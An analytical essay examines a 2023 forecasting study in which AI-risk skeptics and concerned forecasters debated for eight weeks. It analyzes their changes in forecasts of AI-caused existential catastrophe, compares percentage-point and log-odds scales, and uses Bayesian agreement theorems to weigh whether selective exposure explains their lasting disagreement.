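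The concerned group also left timing out of the main points in its summary of the skeptical case. Several skeptics thought dangerous AI might arrive eventually but that 2100 was too soon. Two concerned participants did mention a related point, doubts about very rapid economic growth. Leaving out timing is surprising, given that the median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future about four centuries later than the median concerned participant did.

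The skeptics also credited their opponents with an argument that the opponents seldom made, that people should be very cautious about a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely. This is a reason to take precautions but not to raise a forecast, so someone who thought it was among the best arguments for concern could still stay at 0.1 percent.

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that each side understood the other's views well. This seems fair on the main points, but the test was easy. The researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched. They could have made the test harder by mixing genuine and imitated arguments, removing the names, and asking members of each camp to pick out the imitations. The survey also came at the end, so it can't measure how much anyone learned. Some skeptics may have been able to write the same list in March, since they had already argued about AI in the tournament.

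The researchers asked participants what they thought of the other group in general, but not directly whether it had understood them. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. In their comments, some participants said that the other group misunderstood their arguments or relied on factual errors. These complaints are hard to assess. Some may be accurate, but people in a long argument also sometimes say they have been misunderstood when a good argument has failed to persuade.

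### The forecasts before and after

After eight weeks, the two camps were still far apart on the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics at the start | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics at the end | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned at the start | 28.4% | 25% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned at the end | 23.8% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

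Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Another skeptic's forecast rose only because the first number contained a typo. Among the concerned participants, six lowered their forecasts and none raised them.

The skeptics showed no common movement, and their median rose while their mean fell. One person can account for the whole fall in the mean. One skeptic began at 3 percent and nobody finished above 2 percent, so that person came down by at least one percentage point. Among eleven people, a one-point drop by one person lowers the mean by about 0.09 points, slightly more than the actual fall of 0.08. The most worried skeptic therefore became less worried, the opposite of what Alexander's complaint would suggest.

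The bottom of the skeptics' range rose from one in a billion to one in a million, but the typo could be the reason.

The two camps' final estimates nearly met at the edges. The most worried skeptic finished at 2 percent and the least worried member of the concerned camp at 2.4 percent, although typical members of the two camps were further apart.

Both camps had listed the difficulty of killing everyone as one of the best skeptical arguments. The researchers also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic gave 1 percent, about ten times their figure for existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or permanent collapse. The median concerned participant gave 32 percent. The groups still disagreed widely about an outcome that doesn't require killing everyone, so that difficulty explains only part of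 their disagreement.

Many participants said that numbers like these deserve little trust. Stella, from the concerned group, called her own forecast a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and Gus, a skeptic, thought long-term forecasts of this kind were very unreliable. Such doubt doesn't necessarily make people quick to change their forecasts, since somebody can be very unsure of a number and have no particular reason to move it up rather than down.

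### Reacting to the news

Spring 2023 was an awkward time to measure how arguments affect people's views about AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, then its most capable model, and governments and the public were starting to respond. Participants could follow this news during the study, so any change in their views might have come from the news rather than from each other's arguments.

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave policy responses to AI as the reason. One made the largest change, from 60 to 30 percent, partly because public attitudes had shifted and a slowdown in AI research now looked more achievable. Another went from 25 to 20 percent because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21 to 18 percent after thinking about what regulation the United States and the European Union might adopt.

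These three account for most of the concerned group's movement. The group's mean fell by 4.6 percentage points, or about 51 points in total across eleven people. The three contributed 38 of those points, including 30 from the person who halved their forecast. The median fell from 25 to 20 percent, the same change that one of the three made. The group is so small that the headline result for the concerned side may be one participant's reaction to the news.

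The effect of the debate is hard to separate from the effect of the news. The skeptics had been arguing that society would respond to the danger. James, for instance, thought AI experts underestimated how many guardrails there would be. The participant who moved from 21 to 18 percent said of regulation, "I did not really include this as part of my original model." The participant may well have noticed this gap because of the eight weeks spent talking to skeptics, even if the evidence came from newspapers.

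The other three reductions had less to do with the news. One participant had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans appeared. This is the clearest case of somebody changing a forecast because of evidence about one of the main arguments, in this case an argument that AI is dangerous. Another participant had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", in which AI gains control without necessarily wiping people out, and may have been no less worried about AI than before. The sixth participant gave no reason.

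The study had no comparison group, so the five-point fall in the concerned group's median is only a rough estimate of the arguments' effect, and probably too high. The researchers could have asked a dozen similar people to give forecasts on April 1 and May 31 and only read the news in between, then subtracted their change from the participants' change.

### How far this counts against poor engagement

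Rosenberg and colleagues call the study "moderate evidence" against the idea that the 2022 groups failed to converge because they had not engaged or had not understood each other. They give three reasons: participants worked for many hours with moderators and regular calls, Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended or approved the experts on the concerned side, and each camp could summarize the other's arguments. The researchers also showed participants the results where they could and took suggestions on how to describe the disagreement, which makes the report less likely to caricature either side.

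"Moderate" seems about right for the skeptics, who had the reading, the specialists and the 80 hours, and ended with almost the same views they started with. It seems a little strong for the concerned group, whose members had less than half the hours and no reading list from the other side.

The researchers acknowledge that some participants may still have misunderstood one another. They also suggest that being able to summarize an argument may not be the deepest kind of understanding, and that a deeper kind may take longer to reach. Colin could correctly write down "instrumental convergence is likely" as one of Ruth's best arguments without being able to say how she would answer an objection she hadn't heard before, so a list of three arguments can't show whether he understands her view that well.

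The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether participants in a future attempt would do better if they worked together for longer, did more background research and met in person. It also considers choosing fewer people who get on particularly well and giving them a team of researchers. Any of these changes might produce more agreement, though results from such a selected group would be harder to generalize. The institute also wants to know how typical the AI debate is. If people who disagreed just as strongly about another subject also barely changed their views after eight weeks of the same process, the explanation would probably have little to do with AI.

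## How to measure convergence, and how much to expect

### One change, two sizes

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the change in the 2023 medians as "mild convergence". How mild it was depends on the scale. In percentage points, the gap between the camps was 25 − 0.10 = 24.9 at the start and 20 − 0.12 = 19.9 at the end, so about 20 percent of it disappeared. For log-odds, each median first has to be converted to ln(p/(1−p)):

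| | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ln(0.001/0.999) = −6.91 | ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10 | 5.81 |
| End | ln(0.0012/0.9988) = −6.72 | ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39 | 5.34 |

On this scale the gap shrank by 0.47, or about 8 percent. The likelihood ratio needed to move someone from the skeptics' median to the concerned group's median fell from 333 to 208.

The choice of scale also affects who seems to have moved. In percentage points, the skeptics contributed less than half a percent of the convergence. In log-odds they contributed 39 percent, because their move from 0.10 to 0.12 percent raised the odds by a fifth, while the other camp's move from 25 to 20 percent cut them by a quarter.

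Percentage points are the better scale for most decisions. Suppose a safety program would halve the risk, whatever the risk is. Someone who lowers their forecast from 25 to 20 percent now thinks the program removes 10 points of risk instead of 12.5, which could matter to a government weighing its cost. Someone who goes from 0.10 to 0.12 percent has hardly changed their view of the program's value. But Blake, one of the skeptics, thought a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity called for the same response as a 25 percent chance.

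Log-odds measure persuasion better than percentage points do. An argument that doubles the odds takes Ruth from 25 to 40 percent and Colin from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Both found it equally strong, but anyone counting percentage points would conclude that Colin had ignored it. Since selective exposure is a claim about arguments and evidence, the 8 percent figure is more relevant to it than the 20 percent figure. However, log-odds make tiny differences between very low forecasts look huge.

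### The people behind the medians

The median of eleven forecasts is the sixth highest. In the concerned group, the same person was in sixth place at the start and the end, and went from 25 to 20 percent. Among the skeptics, the person who ended in sixth place went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. If those two had kept their original forecasts and the other twenty had still changed theirs as they did, neither median would have changed.

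Some individual skeptics also changed their forecasts much more than the group did overall. One went from 0.4 to 1.1 percent, partly out of concern about a period when AIs are gaining control over humans but aren't yet clearly superior. That is a change of 1.0 in log-odds, more than any concerned participant's except the one who went from 60 to 30 percent. Another skeptic fell from 0.1 to 0.02 percent.

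Comparing only the first and last forecasts misses some changes of mind. The skeptic who started at 3 percent became more worried about instrumental convergence after discussing it, then ended at 2 percent because regulation of open-source work seemed likely to make AI stagnate. Some changes had little to do with AI. One skeptic raised their forecast after noticing that a collapse before 2100 could count even if extinction came much later, then partly reversed the increase after working out that a world economy below $1 trillion would mean at least 85 percent of people had died.

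Using averages instead of medians doesn't solve the problem:

| How each camp is summarized | Gap at start | Gap at end | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Mean, percentage points | 27.9 | 23.3 | 16% |
| Median, log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | 8% |
| Mean log-odds, forecasts as recorded | 7.23 | 5.99 | 17% |
| Mean log-odds, with one typo corrected | 6.60 | 5.99 | 9% |

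One skeptic's first forecast was one in a million, but a typo made it one in a billion. Correcting the typo removes almost half of the apparent convergence in mean log-odds.

With only 22 participants, chance could also explain some of the changes. All six concerned participants who changed their forecasts lowered them. If rises and falls were equally likely, six changes would all go the same way only one time in 32, so the concerned group probably did become less worried, for whatever reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, which doesn't suggest a shift in either direction.

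Each group's median is less precise than it looks. With eleven people in a group, a standard 93 percent confidence interval for the median runs from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest. At the end of the study, that was 10 to 30 percent for the concerned group and 0.02 to 1 percent for the skeptics. This interval assumes a random sample, which neither group was. The gap between the groups is much too large to be an accident of who took part, but a different eleven people could easily have shifted either median by more than the eight weeks did.

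### Whether 0.1 percent means 0.1 percent

One skeptic started at 0.2 percent and later answered a series of questions that break an AI catastrophe into steps, based on work by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gave about a hundredth of the earlier forecast. The skeptic's two estimates were therefore 4.6 apart in log-odds, about four fifths of the initial gap between the camps. The skeptic explained that the 0.2 percent had been "hedging up", partly from a dislike of forecasting zero, and lowered it to 0.1 percent.

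Even people who work with probabilities for a living or for fun can evidently lose track of very small ones. Another skeptic reported "endlessly arguing with myself over the appropriate number of zeroes", then removed one "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Removing a zero after the decimal point makes a forecast ten times higher, but Rosenberg and colleagues label the change as downward. The skeptic with the typo remembered the mistaken forecast as one in ten million, which is a hundred times higher than the one-in-a-billion figure in the researchers' table.

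The best-known evidence on this problem is the public survey mentioned earlier, in which the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of probabilities, then asked them to fill in X in "1-in-X". The medians dropped to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate fell by a factor of 600,000, or 13.3 in log-odds, which is more than twice the initial distance between the 2023 camps.

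The follow-up asked for odds and also added examples, which included dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). These may have encouraged people to think of very small probabilities. A reader of the results suggested showing the same examples as percentages, or asking for odds with only ordinary examples, such as rolling a five. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the format.

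Other research suggests that format matters, but doesn't suggest an effect this large. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". If "1 in 1,000" also sounds more alarming than "0.1%", a person who wants to express "possible but very unlikely" will choose a smaller probability when asked for odds. In a Scottish study of avalanche warnings, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people sometimes gave lower estimates when asked how often avalanches would occur per 100 slopes or days than when asked for a percentage chance. The study's sliders accepted only whole numbers, so it provides little evidence about risks below 1 percent.

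The institute compared the formats only on the public. The institute employee who thought experts and superforecasters less susceptible reasoned that most experts already had considered views and that superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but a reader replied that a thousandfold effect on superforecasters, though much smaller than the effect on the public, would still change the picture completely. In response to the institute's plan to "identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts," another commenter suggested recalculating the 2022 results with less weight on people who handle small probabilities badly. That would help show how much of the gap comes from disagreement about AI rather than difficulty with small probabilities.

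If the median skeptic's 0.1 percent really meant 1 in 100,000, the initial gap would barely change in percentage points, from 24.9 to 25.0, but it would grow from 5.8 to 10.4 in log-odds. Log-odds are the best scale for measuring persuasion, but they are also the most sensitive to imprecise answers about very small probabilities.

There is also a reason to doubt very low forecasts even when people mean them. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, an expert who calculates a tiny risk has really calculated the risk *if the argument is sound*. The full probability is

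P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(catastrophe | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

Suppose a skeptic's argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 5 percent. The total risk is then about 0.05 percent, 500 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. A skeptic could reply that the risk would be tiny even if this argument failed. The same reasoning applies to the concerned group, since a flaw in a long argument for danger could greatly lower a 25 percent forecast.

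A single probability also leaves out how much its author thinks they know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests dividing a judgment into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I), which add up to one. The probability is then C/(C+N). Lohn shows that the two camps' starting forecasts could come from the same C:

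| | C | N | I | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

With these numbers, the camps would agree about the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, but thinks the participants' reasons suggest that the concerned group's C was actually higher. Still, the framework shows how a debate could affect someone without changing their forecast. If the skeptic in the table ended the debate with C at 0.0001, N at 0.0999 and I at 0.9, they would think they knew much less than before but would still forecast 0.1 percent.

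### What ideal reasoners would do

Coherent forecasters can't expect their forecasts to rise or fall on average, because they would already have made any change they expected. Someone whose forecast is 0.1 percent can therefore give at most a 1-in-250 chance that it will ever reach 25 percent. A 1-in-100 chance would by itself justify a forecast of 0.25 percent today. On a call, one skeptic thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They realized this meant their forecast might already be too low, and were inclined to raise it tenfold.

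The rule is much less restrictive in the other direction. Someone at 25 percent can coherently give up to a 75 percent chance to eventually ending up at 0.1 percent, because they may learn that the danger isn't real. So from each camp's own point of view, a large change by the concerned group was easier to imagine than a large change by the skeptics. This doesn't show which camp was right. Someone who thought the concerned group's 25 percent was correct could reasonably have expected the skeptics to move a long way.

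Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem is more demanding, since it rules out any difference between the probabilities of people who share a prior and have common knowledge of those probabilities. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ruth's probability is 17 percent and Colin's is 0.2 percent, and call everything that is common knowledge between them M. Ruth could have any of several pieces of private information consistent with M, but each would have to lead her to 17 percent, or her number would not be common knowledge. The probability given M alone is an average over those possibilities, so it is also 17 percent. The same argument for Colin gives 0.2 percent. But two people with the same prior must assign the same probability given M, so their numbers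 can't differ.

In practice, Ruth and Colin could reach agreement by exchanging probabilities. Suppose, as before, that both started at 2 percent and each then read one file. When Ruth announces 16.9 percent, Colin can work out that her file multiplied the odds by ten. If he trusts her reasoning, and their files are independent, he multiplies his own odds by ten and returns to 2 percent without reading her file. Ruth does the same with his 0.2 percent, dividing her odds by ten, and also returns to 2 percent.

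David Blackwell and Lester Dubins dropped the assumption of a common prior in a 1962 paper on the merging of opinions. In their theorem, two people watch the same endless stream of observations, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. Both are then certain that their predictions about the rest of the stream will become arbitrarily close.

A bent coin shows how this works. Ruth starts as if she had already seen eight heads and two tails, and Colin as if he had seen the reverse, so she gives the next toss an 80 percent chance of heads and he gives it 20 percent. After ten tosses with five heads, they are at 65 and 35 percent. If the tosses stay evenly split, they are at about 53 and 47 percent after 100 tosses and less than a point apart after 1,000.

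The condition about what each thinks possible is stricter than it sounds. If Ruth were *certain* that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and Colin that it lands heads 40 percent, both would accept that any particular run of tosses could happen. But Ruth would be sure that the long-run share of heads was 60 percent, which Colin thinks impossible, so their opinions would never merge. The theorem also doesn't indicate how quickly opinions merge, and it assumes an endless supply of tosses, whereas humanity can go extinct only once.

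### How the same evidence can push people apart

Suppose Ruth and Colin start at the camps' 2023 medians and receive a series of reports, and they agree that each report doubles the odds of catastrophe.

| Reports so far | Ruth | Colin | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 | 5.81 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.2% | 39.8 | 5.81 |
| 6 | 95.5% | 6.0% | 89.5 | 5.81 |
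| 20 | 99.9997% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 5.81 |

The gap between them in percentage points grows much wider before it finally closes, but the gap in log-odds stays the same because each report adds the same amount to both sides. Ideal reasoners who agree on how to read the evidence can't close a log-odds gap by sharing evidence that is new to both of them. They can close it if one learns something the other already knew, as in the example with the two files. People can also close it by reconsidering how much weight they gave to something, or the probabilities they started with.

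People who weigh a report differently can move apart on both scales. Two members of the concerned group, Vincent and Stella, moved apart when Rosenberg and colleagues asked what they would think if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070. Vincent thought such growth would mean AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella noticed that the question excluded production by AI outside human control, so she thought the growth would show people had managed to control very capable systems.

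| | Current forecast | Forecast if the growth happens | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent | 30% | 60% | 3.5 |
| Stella | 10% | 1% | 1/11 |

Each forecaster's current forecast here follows from the conditional probabilities they gave. If both forecasters saw the growth, the gap between them would increase from 20 to 59 percentage points, and from 1.3 to 5.0 in log-odds. They would then be nearly as far apart as the two camps were at the start of the study, even though neither had made a mistake in updating.

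More observations may not fix this. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), by Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz, proves that two people who are even slightly unsure how the evidence relates to the truth can still disagree substantially after infinitely many shared observations. In the coin example, each toss means the same to both observers, but people watching for a warning sign from AI have to decide what one looks like as they watch, so Vincent and Stella's situation seems closer to the real one.

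### Which assumptions the two exercises met

Of the Blackwell–Dubins conditions, both exercises came closest to meeting the one about possibility, at least on the main question. In 2023, all 22 participants gave forecasts above zero and below 100 percent, so none had ruled out either answer. The 2022 medians were above zero too. Both exercises also gave the two sides a lot of shared material, though in 2022 only from the third stage, and in 2023 the concerned group spent far fewer hours on it than the other group.

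Neither exercise gave participants anything like a long series of observations. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants "started with different priors" and got little new evidence about the future of AI from discussions and online comments. If so, participants also lacked the common prior that Aumann's theorem assumes. Even participants in the same camp disagreed about what the evidence meant, as Vincent's and Stella's answers show.

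Aumann's other condition, common knowledge of each other's probabilities, is harder to judge. Participants could see each other's forecasts once the two sides were in contact. But the theorem requires the probabilities people really believe, and the skeptic who had been hedging a hundredfold was not publishing theirs. Each side also has to trust the reasoning behind the other's forecasts, and Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the two groups did not trust each other's reasoning enough to change their minds much because of each other's opinions. One skeptic did treat the other forecasts as evidence. Citing the wisdom of crowds, they doubled their own forecast to 0.02 percent because most people's were higher.

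## Does the persistent gap count against selective exposure?

In Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), the journalist Dylan Matthews drew a simple lesson from the 2023 study. He wrote that the camps do not disagree because they have different information or have never heard the other view. If they did, the study's "massive exposure to new information and contrary opinions" would have changed their beliefs more. His argument has three premises:

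1. If the camps disagree because they have met different arguments and evidence, giving both the same exposure will shrink the gap a good deal.
2. The exercises gave both camps the same exposure.
3. The gap hardly shrank.

If all three are true, differing exposure is not the main reason the camps disagree.

This is a stronger conclusion than the researchers drew. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether the groups had failed to engage with or understand each other, and thought they had moderate evidence that the groups had not. Ezra Karger was a little firmer in his interview with 80,000 Hours: "I think we can reject this hypothesis, but readers may disagree." Someone could agree with Karger and still think that ten years of different reading produced the disagreement.

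### How much the gap shrank in 2022

The claim that the gap hardly shrank seems well supported for 2023, when the gap fell by 8 percent in log-odds, but less so for 2022. Karger gave 80,000 Hours the medians from the first stage of the 2022 tournament, when participants forecast alone, and they were further apart than the final medians.

| AI extinction by 2100 | First stage | End | Change in log-odds |
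|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% | −0.72 |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% | −0.28 |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 | |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.54 | 2.09 | −0.45 |

The gap shrank by more than half when measured in percentage points and by 18 percent when measured in log-odds. Karger said the change was statistically significant on the usual test, but he gave this little weight because the test assumes that people forecast independently, and these forecasters had been talking to each other for months.

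The convergence was also strange because both groups lowered their forecasts, the superforecasters slightly and the experts by more. If the experts' arguments had persuaded the superforecasters, the superforecasters should have become more worried. The superforecasters may have persuaded the experts, but Karger thought the news could also explain the change, since people were paying more attention to AI safety at the time. He also called dropouts a big problem for comparisons between stages, though he suspected that the people who left would not have changed their minds much anyway.

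The 2022 figures don't rule out the idea that experts had heard too little from skeptics, but they don't support the more popular idea that superforecasters would worry more if they heard the case for worrying.

### Exposure can start a disagreement without keeping it going

The first premise assumes that whatever caused the disagreement is still causing it, which may not be true. Suppose Ruth and Colin, the two invented readers, are alike in every way and both start at 2 percent. Each will eventually read one file of evidence for danger and one against. Each gives full weight to the first file, which changes their odds by a factor of 10. By the time they open the second, they have a view and authors they trust, so it changes their odds by a factor of only 1.5.

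| | First file | Forecast | Second file | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | For danger | 16.9% | Against danger | 12.0% |
| Colin | Against danger | 0.20% | For danger | 0.31% |

They have now read the same things, and more than four fifths of the gap remains, even though exposure is the only thing that ever differed between them. If Colin had opened the other file first, he would be at 12 percent too. An experimenter who met them after their first file, gave each the second, and watched the gap shrink by 18 percent would wrongly conclude that exposure had little to do with their disagreement.

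The order of evidence would not matter to ideal Bayesian reasoners, because multiplying the odds by 10 and dividing them by 10 gives the same answer in either order. It may well matter to real people, particularly if their early reading settles whom they trust. Karger told 80,000 Hours about an exchange in the 2022 tournament. An expert said their forecast came from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that this was one random philosopher's opinion and asked why anyone should trust it. They argued without making progress. The superforecaster now knew what Ord thought, but the expert also had some reason to trust Ord and could not convey it by naming the book.

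Rosenberg and colleagues found something similar when they asked participants what would change their forecasts. In both groups, learning whether their own peers had changed their minds was among the most informative possibilities. The researchers think this is most likely because people would assume their peers had learned something surprising, though deference to one's circle could also explain it. Either way, someone who had found different peers ten years ago would now be listening to different people.

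*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found that many knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that the least familiar were also the least concerned. Exposure might cause concern, but concern could easily lead people to read more. For example, 100 researchers might read one introductory essay on AI risk, and the 30 who find it convincing might go on to read ten more. A survey would then find that the well-read researchers were worried and the others were not, even if the ten extra essays changed nobody's mind. The skeptics of 2023 are a useful check on whether exposure causes concern, since they were about as unconcerned after their extra reading as before.

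To find out whether exposure creates these disagreements, researchers would need people who have no view yet. They could randomly assign each person a month of material from one camp or the other, then swap the material and check whether the two groups still differed a year later. The tournament and the 2023 study both started with people who had already made up their minds, so they can only show whether differing exposure keeps a disagreement going. That is still worth knowing, because anyone who hopes to settle the argument by getting people to read each other's work is relying on differing exposure to be what sustains it.

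### Whether the camps had equal exposure

In 2023, the skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants 31, and only the skeptics had a reading list. The larger difference was in what people had done beforehand. According to the tournament's working paper, 44 percent of the 2022 experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11 percent of the superforecasters.

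A few dozen hours can't do much to balance a long history of one-sided reading. Suppose Ruth has spent 2,000 hours on AI risk, 200 of them on skeptical arguments. If she then spends 31 more hours on skeptical arguments, their share of her total rises from 10 percent to a little over 11 percent.

Hours are a poor measure of exposure, though, because people can pass on conclusions much faster than they reached them. Colin may have spent years collecting predictions of technological upheaval and checking how they turned out, but he can tell Ruth in one minute that three out of fifty came true on time. If she believes him, she has most of the benefit of his work. If most of the camps' evidence can be summarized this way, eight weeks was plenty of time to share it.

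Some knowledge is harder to share than an argument. A researcher who has tested language models every day for three years has seen thousands of small surprises and will have forgotten most of them, but keeps a strong sense of how fast the models are improving. An economist may have an equally strong sense of how slowly companies adopt anything new. Each can describe the impression, but the other would have to take it on trust. If most of the disagreement comes from such impressions, the 2023 study hardly exposed either side to the other's evidence, however well it exposed them to the arguments.

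Karger responds to people who ask for more time by saying there is no evidence that even 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. He also told 80,000 Hours that critics can say of *any* study that people should have engaged for longer. His complaint is fair, because no study could refute someone who says after every failure that people needed more time. But treating 31 hours as a fair trial just because no one has tried 1,000 would be equally unhelpful. Karger conceded that the quality of the debates varied in 2022, when he followed them as an administrator. Some conversations were excellent, and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand."

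In 2023 the group that spent longer on the work moved less, the opposite of what we would expect if more exposure produced more agreement. The skeptics' median moved by 0.18 in log-odds in 80 hours, and the concerned group's by 0.29 in 31. This is weak evidence, because news about AI policy may account for the concerned group's change, but it doesn't support the idea that another 50 hours would have closed the gap.

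Critics sometimes add that many participants already knew the other side's case and so had little left to learn. The skeptics, for example, had argued about AI throughout the 2022 tournament. This is a good reason to expect little movement in 2023, but it does little to defend selective exposure as an explanation for the gap. If the skeptics already knew the arguments in March 2023 and still put the risk at 0.1 percent, lack of exposure wasn't the reason for their forecast.

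### How much of the evidence got across

Some simple algebra makes it possible to ask how badly communication would have to have failed for selective exposure to explain the gap. Assume for now that the camps began with the same prior, and that they agree on the likelihood ratio of every piece of evidence. Let b be the log-odds that both would reach from the evidence they share. Ruth also has evidence that Colin lacks, which adds r to her log-odds. Colin has evidence that Ruth lacks, which takes c off his. Before they meet,

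Ruth = b + r

Colin = b − c

so the gap is r + c. Then they talk, and a fraction f of each person's unshared evidence gets across to the other:

Ruth = b + r − fc

Colin = b − c + fr

The gap is now (1 − f)(r + c), so it has shrunk by the fraction f. For example, if half of the evidence gets across, the gap halves.

In 2023 the gap fell from 5.81 to 5.34, which makes f about 8 percent. The concerned group's median fell by 0.29, which must equal fc, so c is about 3.6. The skeptics' median rose by 0.18, which must equal fr, so r is about 2.3. On these figures, the evidence that only the concerned group had would multiply the odds of catastrophe by nine or ten, and the evidence that only the skeptics had would divide them by about 35. If each camp conveyed all of its evidence to the other, both would end up at 0.9 percent.

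The 0.9 percent figure should not be taken as the answer, because it depends heavily on the one concerned participant who went from 25 to 20 percent and gave the news as the reason. If we attribute that change to the news and count only the skeptics' movement, the gap shrank by 3 percent, and f is also 3 percent.

Either figure is hard to believe, because people who had absorbed 3 or 8 percent of each other's evidence would presumably have been bad at describing each other's views, and these participants were fairly good at it. By a rough count of the lists in Rosenberg and colleagues' report, the concerned group gave six main arguments for its own side, and the skeptics' version of that list included five of them. The skeptics gave six for their side, and the concerned group's version included four. Together, the two groups identified nine of the twelve arguments, or 75 percent.

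So at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong. Suppose that only a share s of the starting gap came from unshared evidence, and that the rest came from different priors or from giving the same evidence different weight. Talking can then remove only fs of the gap. We know that fs was about 8 percent, which leaves these combinations:

| Unshared evidence that got across (f) | Share of the starting gap it could explain (s) |
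|---|---|
| 8% | 100% |
| 16% | 50% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 75% | 11% |
| 100% | 8% |

Unshared evidence can explain at least half of the disagreement only if the camps conveyed no more than about 16 percent of that evidence to each other in eight weeks. If they conveyed 75 percent, unshared evidence explains about a ninth of the disagreement.

The count of nine out of twelve may overstate how many arguments got across during the eight weeks, because participants may have known many of them before the study began. If so, those arguments were not unshared evidence, and selective exposure explains even less of the gap. A better objection is that the count treats all arguments as equally important. The skeptics missed the argument that humanity needs many things to go right to survive. In the earlier example with five steps, the two people ended up at 3 and 67 percent, a difference of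 4.2 in log-odds, which is nearly three quarters of the real gap in 2023. If one missing argument can matter that much, a list that includes the other five may omit most of what matters.

It would be surprising if the skeptics disagreed only because they hadn't heard the argument. At least one concerned participant made it, and the skeptics had two months to hear it. A skeptic who heard it would still have to decide whether survival or catastrophe needs special explanation, and hearing the argument again doesn't settle this.

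The main problem is probably the assumption that both camps agree on likelihood ratios. In the algebra, evidence "gets across" only when the listener gives it the same weight as the speaker does, but someone can repeat an argument perfectly and still give it almost no weight. Stella and Vincent, both in the concerned group, expected to update in opposite directions if the economy grew very fast, so it would be odd if people in opposite camps agreed about what all the evidence meant.

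The 2023 study therefore counts against the simplest form of selective exposure, the idea that each camp would change its mind if it heard the arguments it had been missing. The evidence about the skeptics is stronger than the evidence about the concerned group. The study is much weaker evidence against the idea that years of different reading led the camps to weigh arguments differently. That would also produce what the researchers found, two groups who could state each other's case and were unmoved by it.

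### What would have happened without the debates

Matthews's argument also assumes that the gap would have stayed about the same if the camps had never met. Neither exercise can show whether this is true, because neither had a group that kept forecasting without contact with the other side.

The debates might have had a larger effect than the final forecasts suggest. If participants had only followed the news, the release of GPT-4 might have doubled everyone's odds of catastrophe, and the gap between the medians would then have grown to 39.8 points. It actually ended at 19.9, so in that case the study halved the disagreement in percentage points. People who spend two months talking only to their own side may also become more certain of their views, which would widen the gap in log-odds as well.

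It is just as plausible that the debates had no effect, since the three concerned participants who cited policy news would have seen that news anyway.

The 2022 tournament came closer to having a comparison group, because superforecasters and experts spent weeks in separate teams before they met. Researchers could compare how far people moved in those weeks with how far they moved after the teams were mixed. The comparison would be imperfect, since after weeks of defending a forecast, people may be tired or attached to it when they meet anyone who disagrees. Keeping a randomly chosen half of the teams unmixed until the end would have been better, and was feasible with 169 participants. With 22, it would have left five or six people from each camp in each half, so a single change like the drop from 60 to 30 percent could have decided the result.

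### Choosing people who had not been persuaded

The researchers chose the 2023 skeptics from people whose forecasts of AI extinction were below 1 percent in the 2022 tournament, when they had already spent months on the subject. A superforecaster whom the experts had persuaded to say 5 percent was not eligible, so the selection tended to favor people who had already resisted the experts' arguments.

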